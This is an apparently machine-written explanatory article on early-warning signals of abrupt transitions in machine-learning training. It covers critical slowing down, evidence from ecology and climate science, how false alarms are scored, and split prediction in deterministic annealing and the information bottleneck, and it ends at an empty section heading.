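# Early-warning indicators of abrupt transitions in machine-learning training

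## What a critical transition is and how a surface could announce one

A critical transition is a large change in a system's state that follows a small change in its conditions. For example, a clear lake can turn murky after years of slowly rising nutrients, or a fish stock can collapse after the fishing fleet grows only a little. Neural networks, the programs behind most current machine learning, can change just as suddenly while they train. Little seems to happen for thousands of steps, and then, within a short stretch, the network acquires a skill or begins to represent some feature of its data, or its error rises sharply.

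An early-warning indicator is a quantity that shifts before an abrupt transition because the transition is near. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such indicators for about twenty years, using theory from the physics of phase transitions (freezing, boiling, the magnetisation of iron). The theory carries over to training because training is also movement on a surface, and the shape of the surface around a system's current state determines how that state responds to a disturbance. Three features of the surface could provide a warning: a curvature that shrinks to zero, a kink or jump in some derivative of the lowest attainable loss, and a second minimum that becomes lower than the first. They are not equally useful, because a feature that changes only at the moment of transition gives no advance warning.

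### Training as descent on a surface

A neural network computes its output by way of a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The training loss is a single number for how badly the network does on its training data. Plot the loss against all the parameters at once and the result is the loss surface, a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each parameter and the loss as its height. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, moves the parameters w a short step downhill, over and over:

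w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The gradient ∇L points up the steepest slope, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Training usually estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data. Noise in the estimate makes the parameters jitter as they descend, and even at the bottom of a valley. They are constantly disturbed by small amounts, and the way they slide back after each disturbance carries information about the valley.

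The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the valley's shape. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface in different directions, and the largest is called the sharpness. The valley has steep walls in directions where the curvature is large and positive, and an almost flat floor where it is near zero. If any curvature is negative, the surface curves downward in that direction and the point is not a minimum.

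Two more terms come from physics. The control parameter is the quantity whose change drives the transition. It can be temperature, the amount of data, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or, with reservations discussed below, training time. The order parameter is zero on one side of the transition and non-zero on the other. Examples are the magnetisation of iron and the strength with which a network represents a feature it had previously ignored.

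Low loss alone does not decide where a noisy system spends its time, because a broad valley catches more of the jitter than a narrow one. The free energy of a region of parameter space takes account of both:

F = −T log Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw over the region.

T is the temperature, which stands for the strength of the noise. Z measures the volume of the region but gives points of low loss a large weight and points of high loss almost none. The lower the free energy, the more the system prefers the region. For a valley with lowest loss L₀ and curvatures k₁, k₂ and so on, the integral is a product of Gaussian integrals, and it gives

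F ≈ L₀ + (T/2) Σ log(kᵢ / 2πT),

so flat directions lower the free energy. Suppose one narrow valley has loss 0 and curvature 100, and a wide one has loss 0.1 and curvature 1, each in a single dimension. Their free energies are equal when T = 0.2/log 100, about 0.043. Below that temperature the system prefers the narrow valley, and above it the wide one, even though its loss is higher. As T goes to zero the free energy reduces to the lowest loss in the region.

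### A continuous transition and an abrupt one

One parameter x is enough to show both kinds of transition. Take the potential

V(x) = a x² + x⁴,

with a as the control parameter. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, use the same form for a magnet. While a is positive there is one minimum, at x = 0, and the curvature there is 2a. Lower a slowly and the bottom of the valley flattens, until at a = 0 the curvature is gone. For negative a the old minimum has become a small hill with a new minimum on either side, at x = ±√(−a/2). The order parameter x therefore grows from zero without a jump. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition. It is reversible, since raising a again brings the two minima back together at zero along the same path.

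To get an abrupt transition, we can fix a at −2, which gives the potential two equally deep wells, at x = −1 and x = +1, with a hill between them. We then add a term −hx, which tilts the potential, and h becomes the control parameter. As h increases through 0, the deeper well switches from the left one to the right one, and the preferred state jumps from −1 to +1 in a first-order transition.

A system in the left well need not follow the jump, however. A barrier separates the wells, and as long as the noise is too weak to carry the system over it, the system stays in the left well, now the higher of the two minima. This is called a metastable state. Hagstrom and Levin give the example of diamond, which has a higher free energy than graphite at ordinary temperatures but does not turn into it. The metastable state lasts until the tilt removes it. At h = 8/(3√3), about 1.54, the left minimum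 and the top of the barrier meet and disappear, and the system slides into the right well even without noise. This value of the control parameter is called the spinodal, and the event is known in dynamical systems theory as a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The figures for the left well before this point follow directly from the formula for the potential.

| Tilt h | Position of the left minimum | Curvature there | Height of the barrier |
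|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.93 | 6.4 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | −0.84 | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 1.1 | 0.004 |
| 1.54 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

As the tilt h decreases again, the system stays in the right well past h = 0, until that well disappears at h = −1.54. Between the two spinodals, the state depends on which side the system came from. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it is why undoing the cause of a collapse often doesn't reverse the collapse.

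The left well's shape shows no abrupt change at h = 0, where the wells swap order of depth. Its curvature there is 8 and has been falling smoothly. This is central to Hagstrom and Levin's argument that many of the collapses people want to foresee resemble first-order transitions, which have no local precursor. Hagstrom and Levin argue that warning is still possible because real systems seldom jump at the point of equal depth, and instead stay in the metastable state until they are at or near the spinodal, where the curvature does vanish.

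Curvature falls differently on the approach to a spinodal than on the approach to a continuous transition. In the first potential, the curvature 2a falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Near the spinodal, it falls as the square root of that distance, so most of the drop comes late. At h = 1.5, 97 per cent of the way to the spinodal, the left well still has a seventh of its original curvature. Extending a straight line through early measurements of the curvature will therefore place the spinodal too far away. Near the spinodal, the square of the curvature falls linearly.

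### Critical slowing down

Vanishing curvature would be of little use as a warning if it were visible only to someone with the whole Hessian in hand. It also shows in how the system fluctuates. Let x be the distance from the bottom of a well of curvature k. The slope pulls x back with a force −kx, while noise of strength D keeps kicking it:

dx = −k x dt + √(2D) dW,

where dW stands for independent random kicks. Average over the noise and x obeys dx/dt = −kx, so a displacement shrinks as exp(−kt). The relaxation time is 1/k. For the variance v, the pull removes 2kv per unit of time and the noise adds 2D, and the two balance when v = D/k. The memory of earlier kicks fades at the same rate as any other displacement, so the correlation between x now and x a time t later is exp(−kt).

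All three quantities grow as k falls, which physicists call critical slowing down. With D = 0.01 and k falling from 1 to 0.1, the relaxation time rises from 1 to 10 and the variance from 0.01 to 0.1. The lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings one unit of time apart) rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer who knows nothing about the surface could see these changes in a record of x alone.

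Gradient descent moves in steps, and the corresponding equation is

x(t+1) = (1 − ηk) x(t) + noise.

The factor 1 − ηk is the autocorrelation at lag 1, and it approaches 1 as k goes to zero. With a step size of 0.1 and the same two curvatures, it rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Unlike the continuous equation, the discrete one also becomes unstable when ηk exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. This instability causes many loss spikes, when curvature grows too large for the learning rate.

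Of these quantities, only the variance depends on the noise strength D. If the noise gets stronger, the variance rises even though the well has not changed, while the relaxation time and the autocorrelation stay the same. In training, D depends on the batch size, the learning rate and how much the gradients differ between examples, and it can drift during a run. A rise in variance without a matching rise in autocorrelation is therefore weak evidence of an approaching transition.

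A network also has many directions, each with its own curvature, and the slowing down occurs only along the one that is becoming flat. The loss sums over all of them, so it may barely change. The warning sign is a particular curvature that was positive and is falling toward zero. Zero curvature alone is not enough, because some directions are flat throughout training. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network computes, so the surface is always flat along that direction.

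### Why a kink comes too late

Physicists classify transitions by smoothness. Let L*(c) be the minimised loss, the lowest loss that any parameter setting attains when the control parameter equals c. L* is non-analytic wherever one of its derivatives jumps, and the order of the transition is the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps. In the tilted potential, the slope of L* with respect to h equals −x at the deepest minimum. This slope is close to +1 just below h = 0 and close to −1 just above, so the first derivative jumps and the graph of L* has a kink. In the untilted potential, L* is 0 for positive a and −a²/4 for negative a. Its slope is continuous at a = 0, but its second derivative jumps from −1/2 to 0 as a increases through 0.

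In the untilted potential, L* stays at zero as a falls from 1 towards 0, even at a = 0.001. Its second derivative jumps at a = 0, but detecting that jump requires measurements at a < 0, after the transition. A kink or a jump therefore marks a transition but cannot by itself be used to predict one.

The response to a small push grows before the transition. Adding a slight tilt h to the untilted potential moves the minimum by h/(2a), which is h divided by the curvature k. A push of 0.001 moves it by 0.001 when a = 0.5 and by 0.01 when a = 0.05. The response per unit of push is therefore 1/k, the same factor that appears in the variance and the relaxation time, so the only part of non-analyticity that can serve as a warning is vanishing curvature, measured in another way.

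When a second minimum overtakes the first, an observer who knows where both are can compute their free energies, track the gap as it closes and predict the crossing point. The well the system occupies gives no sign of the crossing on its own. Even knowing the crossing point doesn't tell the observer when the system will jump, because it may stay in the metastable state for a long time afterwards.

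Noise and finite size blur the picture further. As Hagstrom and Levin point out, averages over the states of a finite system change smoothly with the control parameter, and true jumps appear only in the limit of infinite size. The two wells show how. At temperature T the slope of the free energy with respect to the tilt is close to −tanh(h/T), a smooth curve that passes from +1 to −1 over a range of h a few T wide. If the system consists of N such units that move together, the range shrinks by a factor of N. The variance in the untilted potential stays finite as well. At a = 0, where D/k would be infinite, the x⁴ term holds the particle in, and with D = 0.01 the variance is 0.034. Curves from a single network will thus look steep at best, and the way to tell a transition from an ordinary steep change is to see whether the curve sharpens as the system grows. (The minimised loss, which involves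 no noise, can have an exact kink even in a small network. Networks trained with weight decay, where all three signals can be calculated, are a case of this.)

### A swept setting and a single run

Two different experiments are both described as looking for a transition in training. In one, a researcher trains many networks to completion, each at a different value of some setting, and compares the finished networks. Each network sits at or near a minimum and the setting is a genuine control parameter, so everything above applies. The warning is then a trend across networks, and its lead is measured by how far the setting is from its value at the transition.

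The other experiment follows one network through a single run to predict what will happen later in that run. With fixed data and settings, the loss surface stays the same while the network moves across it, and for most of the run the network is not at a minimum. Curvature can therefore be said to vanish "over time" only if the network moves slowly along the floor of a valley while settling quickly in all other directions. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) names this separation of time scales as a core requirement of the method. The separation must eventually break down. If the curvature k falls at a steady rate r, the time left is k/r and the relaxation time is 1/k, and the two are equal when k = √r. If k falls from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, the fluctuations keep up with the change until about 100 steps before the end, which leaves ample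 time for a warning. If the same fall takes 25 steps, they stop keeping up 5 steps before the end, when too few steps have passed to estimate a variance.

A single run can also change abruptly without any transition of the surface. Near a saddle, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction, a small displacement along that direction grows exponentially. If it starts at one millionth and grows by one per cent per step, it takes about 1,400 steps to reach 1, and only the last 230 of them to grow from 0.1 to 1. On a plot of the loss, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. The negative curvature is present from the start, so the Hessian shows that a way down exists, but the timing of the drop depends on how small the first displacement was.

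### The record in ecology and climate science

The best-controlled test of the theory used yeast. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew budding yeast in sucrose. The cells break sucrose down outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have released. A sparse population therefore does badly, and below a critical density it dies out. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium. The control parameter was the dilution factor (750 means that one part in 750 is transferred), which acts like a death rate. By starting cultures at many densities, the researchers located the stable density and the critical density at eight dilution factors. The two densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, and above 1,600 every population collapsed. The team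 had thus mapped the spinodal by experiment before looking for warning signs of it.

They then let at least 46 replicate populations settle at a fixed dilution factor and tracked their fluctuations for five days. The standard deviation more than doubled as the dilution factor approached the spinodal. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold, in part because the mean was falling. Both began to climb around a dilution factor of 1,000. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated went from under two days to more than a week, starting to rise at a dilution factor of about 1,200. Resilience also fell in a direct test. After a day in salty medium, populations at low dilution recovered and those at higher dilution died out. Skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, showed no trend, although other researchers had proposed it as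 a further signal.

This is a clear success for critical slowing down under the conditions the theory requires. Each population had settled at a fixed setting, with dozens of replicates per setting, so the experiment corresponds to the sweep across finished networks. A closer parallel to a warning within one run is an experiment by Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*. They filmed 30 small cultures of the single-celled *Paramecium* every three hours. Ten received a little more copper every day, ten received predatory flatworms all at once, and ten served as controls. In the copper-treated cultures, the coefficient of variation of abundance diverged from that of the controls 26 hours, or 1.13 generations, before the collapse. The two other standard indicators they computed were less informative. Swimming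 speed had dropped about a generation before the coefficient of variation diverged, so a measurement specific to the organism gave an earlier warning than the generic statistic. The cultures suddenly exposed to flatworms showed no ordered sequence of signs. The analysis excluded one of the ten controls, which collapsed for no known reason.

Researchers have also acted on such a signal. The University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* describes how they slowly fertilised a lake and stopped when their indicators passed preset limits. The algae soon declined, while a nearby lake that was fertilised continuously had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

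In all these successes, the system was pushed slowly towards a loss of stability, but many abrupt changes have other causes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list three besides the spinodal. A series of random fluctuations can carry the system over the barrier while its well is still intact. The conditions can change too fast for the system to follow, even though a stable state exists at every moment. A single outside shock can also push the system into the other well. The curvature does not go to zero first in any of these cases, so there is no slowing down to detect.

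Jumps by chance deserve the most attention here because training is noisy. The typical wait for one grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. In the tilted potential with D = 0.1, moving the tilt from 0 to 1 lowers the barrier from 1 to 0.2, which cuts the exponential factor in the waiting time by a factor of about 3,000. The curvature only drops from 8 to 4.4, which raises the variance by a factor of 1.8. A noisy system will therefore tend to leave the metastable state well before the spinodal, after a rise in variance that a short record might not show.

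Measuring the wrong variable can also miss a warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* simulates a predator that feeds on a prey species with juvenile and adult stages, and slowly raises the predator's death rate until its population collapses. The numbers of predators and adult prey gave no warning, however noise entered the model. Juvenile numbers did, but only if the noise affected the juveniles alone or all three groups independently. When the noise affected all three groups in step, none of them gave a warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add cases in which variance and autocorrelation fall before the transition instead of rising, because the changing conditions squeeze the well instead of flattening it. Slowing down also precedes continuous, harmless transitions, so a warning does not show what kind of change is coming.

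### False alarms, and how to score a warning

A more basic objection is to how researchers gathered their evidence. Many early studies took historical records known to end in a collapse and looked for rising variance or autocorrelation before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed the problem with this by simulating populations under constant conditions. Nothing in the model approached a spinodal, but occasionally a population died out by chance. They selected 266 of these cases, cut each record off before the population crossed the critical density, and measured how steadily variance and autocorrelation had risen. These populations tended to show the supposed warning, and in many of them the trend was clearly stronger than in surviving populations from the same model.

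This happens because of the selection. A population that reaches the critical density by chance has to get there through a quick series of steps in the same direction, because the pull back towards equilibrium grows with distance. Such a series looks variable and autocorrelated. Although a collapse did follow the alarm in these populations, Boettiger and Hastings argue that it was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, and that most populations in the same position would have returned to equilibrium. Measuring how often a collapse follows a warning, rather than how often a warning precedes a collapse, requires a sample that includes populations that did not collapse.

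A companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), measured how reliably indicators detect an approaching transition. It examined a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory culture of water fleas and a glaciation recorded in an Antarctic ice core. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two equations to each record, one for a stable well and one for a well approaching a spinodal, and generated 500 artificial records from each equation. They could then count how often an indicator told the two cases apart. They tested two indicators, the trend in variance and a likelihood test that directly compares how well the two equations fit a record.

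| Record | Data points | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: likelihood test | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Same: likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random in 5 per cent of cases would catch 5 per cent of the collapses. Rising variance did no better on the two real records. The likelihood test did far better on the longest record, but the data were artificial and met the test's assumptions, so this was the most favourable trial possible.

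Early-warning indicators have also performed poorly on field data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than a coin toss, even when the data were prepared in the way that most favoured each method. A neural network trained to recognise approaching transitions caught 92 per cent of them in monthly data, but it also raised the alarm in about 80 per cent of the series where none was coming. A study that included only lakes approaching a transition would have missed these false alarms. Part of the problem was that real critical transitions were rare. Only four of the eighteen plankton communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met the study's criteria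 for one.

In climate science, a detector that works well on the system it was trained on can also fail on others. Dylewsky (2022), in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, trained a neural network on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that is physicists' standard example of a phase transition. On fresh Ising data, the network stayed highly accurate up to nearly 150 time steps ahead. On abrupt shifts in large climate simulations, its results ranged from good to worse than chance, depending on the climate model. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, found similarly uneven results across three simple simulated systems. A detector trained on one could do almost as well on another or fail completely, and swapping the training and test systems could change the result.

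Any proposed warning in machine learning should report three measures that come from this history. Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the transition it announces. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs, meaning training runs without a transition, in which the alarm sounds, so measuring it requires such runs. The detection rate is the share of real transitions that the alarm catches. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so it is hard to judge an indicator from a single pair of them. The usual remedy is to plot detection against false alarms for every threshold and report the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for a useless one. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* uses a simpler score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The researchers cut the food supply of *Didinium*,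 a predatory microbe, at different speeds, and the best indicators scored about 0.7 under slow cuts and 0.6 under fast ones.

An indicator's lead time means little unless the indicator is also tested on runs without a transition. If a transition comes near the end of a long run, an alarm that goes off at a random step will usually precede it, often by thousands of steps. Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. A test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, repeated at 100 independent checkpoints, will go off at least once in 63 per cent of runs without a transition. These runs need to be as long as the runs with transitions, because shorter runs leave fewer chances for false alarms and make the indicator look better than it is.

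How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common the transition is. Suppose an indicator catches 90 per cent of transitions with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and one run in a hundred contains a transition. Of 10,000 runs, 90 will give a correct alarm and 495 a false one, so an alarm is right about 15 per cent of the time. Ecologists can rarely do much about this because they often have only a single history of a single lake to study. Boettiger and Hastings saw replicated experiments as the solution, and a small network can be retrained from new random starts, both with and without the transition, as many times as computing resources allow.

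## Clustering at falling temperature, where one eigenvalue predicts each split

Clustering divides data points into groups and represents each group by a single point, its centre. It is far simpler than training a neural network, but its solution can also change abruptly, when one cluster splits into two. The data alone determine when the first split occurs. Deterministic annealing, which the engineer Kenneth Rose and colleagues developed from 1990 onwards, shows this most clearly.

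Deterministic annealing was designed to avoid bad solutions. The standard clustering algorithm assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Its result depends heavily on where the centres start. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) describes 25 runs of this algorithm on data drawn from six groups. Four runs in five got stuck at an average squared error of 12.5, and the best reached 6.4. Deterministic annealing reached 5.7 on the same data.

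### Soft assignments

Deterministic annealing lets every point belong to all the centres at once, in different proportions. With centres y₁, y₂ and so on, and a temperature T, the share of point x that goes to centre j is

p(j | x) = exp(−|x − yⱼ|²/T) / Σᵢ exp(−|x − yᵢ|²/T).

Take centres at −0.5 and +0.5 and a point at +1. At T = 10 the nearer centre gets 55 per cent of the point, and at T = 0.5 it gets 98 per cent. For a given temperature, the best centres are those that minimise the free energy

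F = −T × (average over x of log Σⱼ exp(−|x − yⱼ|²/T)).

This equals the average squared distance between points and centres, minus T times the entropy of the assignments, which measures how evenly the centres share the points. Entropy plays the same role here as the volume of a valley did in the free energy defined earlier.

The algorithm starts at a high temperature. It alternates between updating the shares and moving each centre to the weighted mean of its points until F stops falling, then lowers T a little and continues from there. While T is high, entropy dominates, every centre gets an equal share of every point, and all the centres sit at the mean of the data. There is effectively one cluster, however many centres the user supplies, and it splits as T falls.

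### Why the split comes at twice the variance

Two data points, at −1 and +1, are enough to show the split. Put two centres at −s and +s, so that s = 0 means a single cluster and s is the order parameter. The free energy is then

F(s) = 1 + s² − T log(2 cosh(2s/T)),

and for small s

F(s) ≈ constant + (1 − 2/T) s² + (4/3T³) s⁴.

This has the same form as the potential ax² + x⁴ used earlier for a continuous transition, with 1 − 2/T in place of a. The curvature at s = 0 is 2(1 − 2/T), which is positive above T = 2, zero at T = 2 and negative below T = 2, where the two centres move apart. The variance of the data is 1, so the split occurs when T is twice the variance.

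| Temperature T | Curvature at s = 0 | Distance of each centre from the mean | Iterations to shrink a small separation tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 6 |
| 2.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no steady rate |
| 1.9 | −0.11 | 0.38 | it grows |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | 0.78 | it grows |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.96 | it grows |

The last column is critical slowing down, visible in the algorithm's own iterations.

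The general case needs only a little more. Suppose k centres sit together at the mean μ of a cluster with covariance matrix C, whose eigenvalues are the variances of the cluster along its principal axes. Move centre j by a small vector φⱼ, and write φ̄ for the average of these moves. The first-order change in F is zero, and Bayati, Salapaka and Talebi (2026), in *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?*, give the second derivative as

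(4/T) × (average of (φ̄·(x − μ))²) + (2/k) Σⱼ φⱼ·(I − 2C/T)φⱼ.

The first term is never negative, and it vanishes if two centres move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Stability therefore depends on the matrix I − 2C/T. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1 − 2λ/T, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of C, and this reaches zero at

T = 2λ.

The centres separate along the axis with that largest variance, which is the direction in which the cluster is most spread out.

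For the first split, C is the covariance of the whole data set, so one can compute the critical temperature before annealing begins. In the yeast and lake studies, researchers had to watch for a trend in fluctuations instead. Rose suggested using such predictions to cool quickly between splits and slowly near them.

### Later splits and the limits of a local test

After the first split, each cluster has its own covariance, in which each point is weighted by its share in that cluster. These shares change with T, so the critical temperature moves as the system approaches it. Rose's doctoral thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, therefore gives exact critical values for the first split and approximate ones for later splits. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) estimates the next split in the same way, from the largest eigenvalue within each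 existing cluster. In one of Rose's examples, with six equally spread round groups, the number of clusters rose from one to six in separate steps and then jumped to 19. At that temperature all six groups became unstable at once, and because a round group has no longest axis, no direction of splitting was favored.

The test also examines only small movements of the centres. Rose notes that the derivation ignores higher derivatives, so the condition is necessary for a split but not sufficient. A distant second minimum of the free energy can become lower than the first while the curvature at the first is still positive. Take 99 points at 0 and one at 10, and use Rose's preferred version of the method, which weights each centre by the share of the data it represents. The variance is 0.99, so a single centre stays stable down to T = 1.98. Yet at T = 10, two centres at 0 and 10 already have a lower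 free energy than the single one (0.56 against 0.99). An algorithm that follows the existing minimum therefore stays in a metastable state for most of the cooling. The eigenvalue correctly predicts when that algorithm will split the cluster, but not when two clusters become the better solution.

The objective also affects how exact the threshold is. *Optimizing an Organized Modularity Measure for Topographic Graph Clustering* (2010) applies annealing to graphs, where the corresponding formula gives only an upper limit. The single-cluster state is certainly stable above that limit, but the first split may come at a much lower temperature.

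Recent work has mostly kept the test and applied it more widely. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) recovers the same threshold in different units, and *Autonomy-Aware Clustering* (2025) extends the Hessian calculation to points that may leave their assigned cluster. Bayati and colleagues instead hold the temperature fixed and calculate how far the data would have to move for a cluster to reach the threshold. If the points may move in any direction, the smallest sufficient root-mean-square shift is √(T/2) − √λ. For the points at −1 and +1 at T = 4, this is 0.41. Moving them to −1.41 and +1.41 doubles the variance to 2, which equals T/2.

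A margin of this kind contains information that the error does not. Bayati and colleagues compared two clusterings of the same data with identical average error. When the points could move only horizontally, one clustering withstood a shift more than three times as large as the other did before a cluster reached the threshold. They also calculated a margin for mergers, the smallest shift that brings two clusters close enough to merge. On 5,000 points in 15 overlapping groups, raising T from 0.10 to 0.12 increased the split margin from 0.0072 to 0.0126 and reduced the merger margin from 0.0160 to 0.0079. The nearest transition changed from a split to a merger, although the data and the clusters were the same.

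### The information bottleneck

The same calculation carries over to a problem closer to what neural networks do. Suppose we want to compress an input X, such as an image, into a representation Z that still allows us to predict a label Y. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000 in *The information bottleneck method*, minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises detail about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets their relative weight. An encoder p(z|x) assigns each input probabilistically to values of Z, much as annealing assigns points to centres, and β acts as an inverse temperature. Z depends on Y only through X, so it cannot contain more information about Y than about X. *On the Information Bottleneck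 for Stable Variables* (2026) explains that the best encoder therefore discards everything for β up to 1.

As β rises past certain values, the best encoder begins to keep new distinctions. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, define a transition as the point where the optimal encoder is about to turn from a minimum into a saddle. For any small change to the encoder, they compare the second-order rise in I(X;Z) with the second-order rise in I(Y;Z). The smallest value this ratio can take is called G. As long as β is below G, every small change costs more than it gains, and the transition comes when

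G = β.

They also show that, under mild conditions, G = 1/ρ², where ρ is the strongest correlation that remains, once Z is known, between any function of the input and any function of the label. So each transition adds the strongest pattern still missing from the representation. For discrete data, ρ is a singular value of a matrix of probabilities, so a standard routine can compute it.

If a yes-or-no input has a label that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the correlation between input and label is 0.8, so the first transition should come at β = 1/0.64, or about 1.56. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) studies a binary problem whose maximum information, 0.53 bits, matches that error rate. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue crossed zero at β of about 1.57, and the representation began to carry information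 at about 1.6. With smoothing terms added to the objective, the eigenvalue fell to a small positive value and then rose again without a transition, so extrapolating from its early decline would have given a false alarm.

The slope of the minimised objective with respect to β is −I(Y;Z). When I(Y;Z) rises continuously from zero, only the second derivative of the objective is discontinuous. This discontinuity marks the transition but, as in the untilted potential, gives no warning of it.

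### Predicting when an image classifier learns each class

Wu and Fischer's algorithm finds the transitions without training a model at every β. It first trains one ordinary classifier to estimate how likely each label is for each image. It then picks a value of β, computes the best encoder for it, calculates G, and uses that G as the next β. β rises until it matches G, which marks a transition. The algorithm then increases β slightly to search for the next one.

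The first data set was artificial, with three inputs, three labels, and every probability known. The transitions came at β = 2.066 and 5.623, exactly where G equaled β. At the first transition, the encoder began to separate one input from the other two, and at the second it separated those two from each other.

The first image experiment used handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Wu and Fischer gave some images wrong labels, at a different rate for each digit, and trained separate networks at many values of β. Each run held β at 100 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), lowered it to the target value over the next 600, and kept it there for 800 more. The algorithm predicted three transitions. The first two predictions closely matched the values of β at which the networks began to recognise the digits 3 and 0. The digit 1 had by far the noisiest labels, and the networks learned it last, as predicted,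 but at a lower β than the algorithm predicted. The networks learned the digits in the order 2, 3, 0, 1, from the most reliable labels to the least.

For the harder test they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 20 per cent of the labels wrong. They trained 251 networks, one for each β from 1.0 to 6.0 in steps of 0.02. The algorithm predicted nine transitions. It placed the onset of learning accurately and predicted no transitions between β = 1.21 and 1.61, where the measured information rose smoothly. It also marked both ends of a range just below β = 2 in which accuracy fell as β rose. It seems to have missed some later transitions, and several of its predictions had no obvious counterpart in the information curve. Wu and Fischer suspect it missed transitions because large networks minimise only a computable approximation to the objective.

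These are real advance predictions because they come from a single classifier trained without any bottleneck. Their accuracy on photographs is harder to judge because Wu and Fischer picked out the observed transitions by eye and give no count of hits and misses. They expect the number of transitions to be at most one less than the number of classes. Nine transitions fit that limit for ten classes, but this is weak evidence because some of the nine are not visible in the curve. Unlike the digit experiment, the photograph experiment doesn't link individual classes to individual transitions.

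### What ordinary training lacks

Prediction works in these systems because three conditions hold. The objective has a formula, so a researcher can differentiate it twice. The researcher knows which state to test, either all centres at the mean or the best encoder for the current β. Finally, the control parameter changes slowly and the system settles at each value, so the system is in the state whose curvature the researcher calculated.

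Ordinary training meets only the first condition. The loss has a formula, but nobody knows in advance which point of the loss surface a network will occupy at step 10,000, and the network is usually still moving when it gets there. Even in annealing, the split appears later than predicted if the algorithm lowers the temperature before the separation has had time to grow. In the two-point example, each iteration below T = 2 multiplies a tiny separation by about 2/T. A separation of one millionth therefore needs about 225 iterations to reach 0.1 at T = 1.9, and about 17 at T = 1.

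*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) applies the clustering threshold to networks during training. A small clustering model, the probe, takes the network's internal activations as input without influencing them, and learns its own centres and temperature. Yang records when that temperature falls below twice the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance. The threshold is exact for the probe, but it marks where the curvature of the probe's objective vanishes, not the curvature of the network's loss.

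The difference shows in Yang's tests on grokking, in which a network generalises abruptly, long after it has fitted its training data. Yang trained small networks on addition modulo a prime number in 15 runs, and in all of them the probe crossed its threshold between steps 34 and 60. The crossing came at about step 37 with a weight decay of either 1.0 or 0.3, but generalisation came at about step 8,900 with 1.0 and step 38,000 with 0.3. The three runs without weight decay also crossed at about step 36 but had not generalised by step 50,000. They may just have needed longer, because runs with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps. Yang's crossing therefore gives a long lead time but almost no information about when generalisation will come, which has to be estimated from the weight decay.

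Yang also trained image networks with deliberately harmful settings. In one run, the ratio between the probe's threshold and its temperature diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the network's accuracy did. Yang ran each setting only once and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the results. The ratio also diverged at epoch 2 in a run with smaller batches, but that run ended with higher accuracy than the healthy one, at about 70 per cent against 55 per cent.

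## Networks trained with weight decay, where all three signals can be calculated

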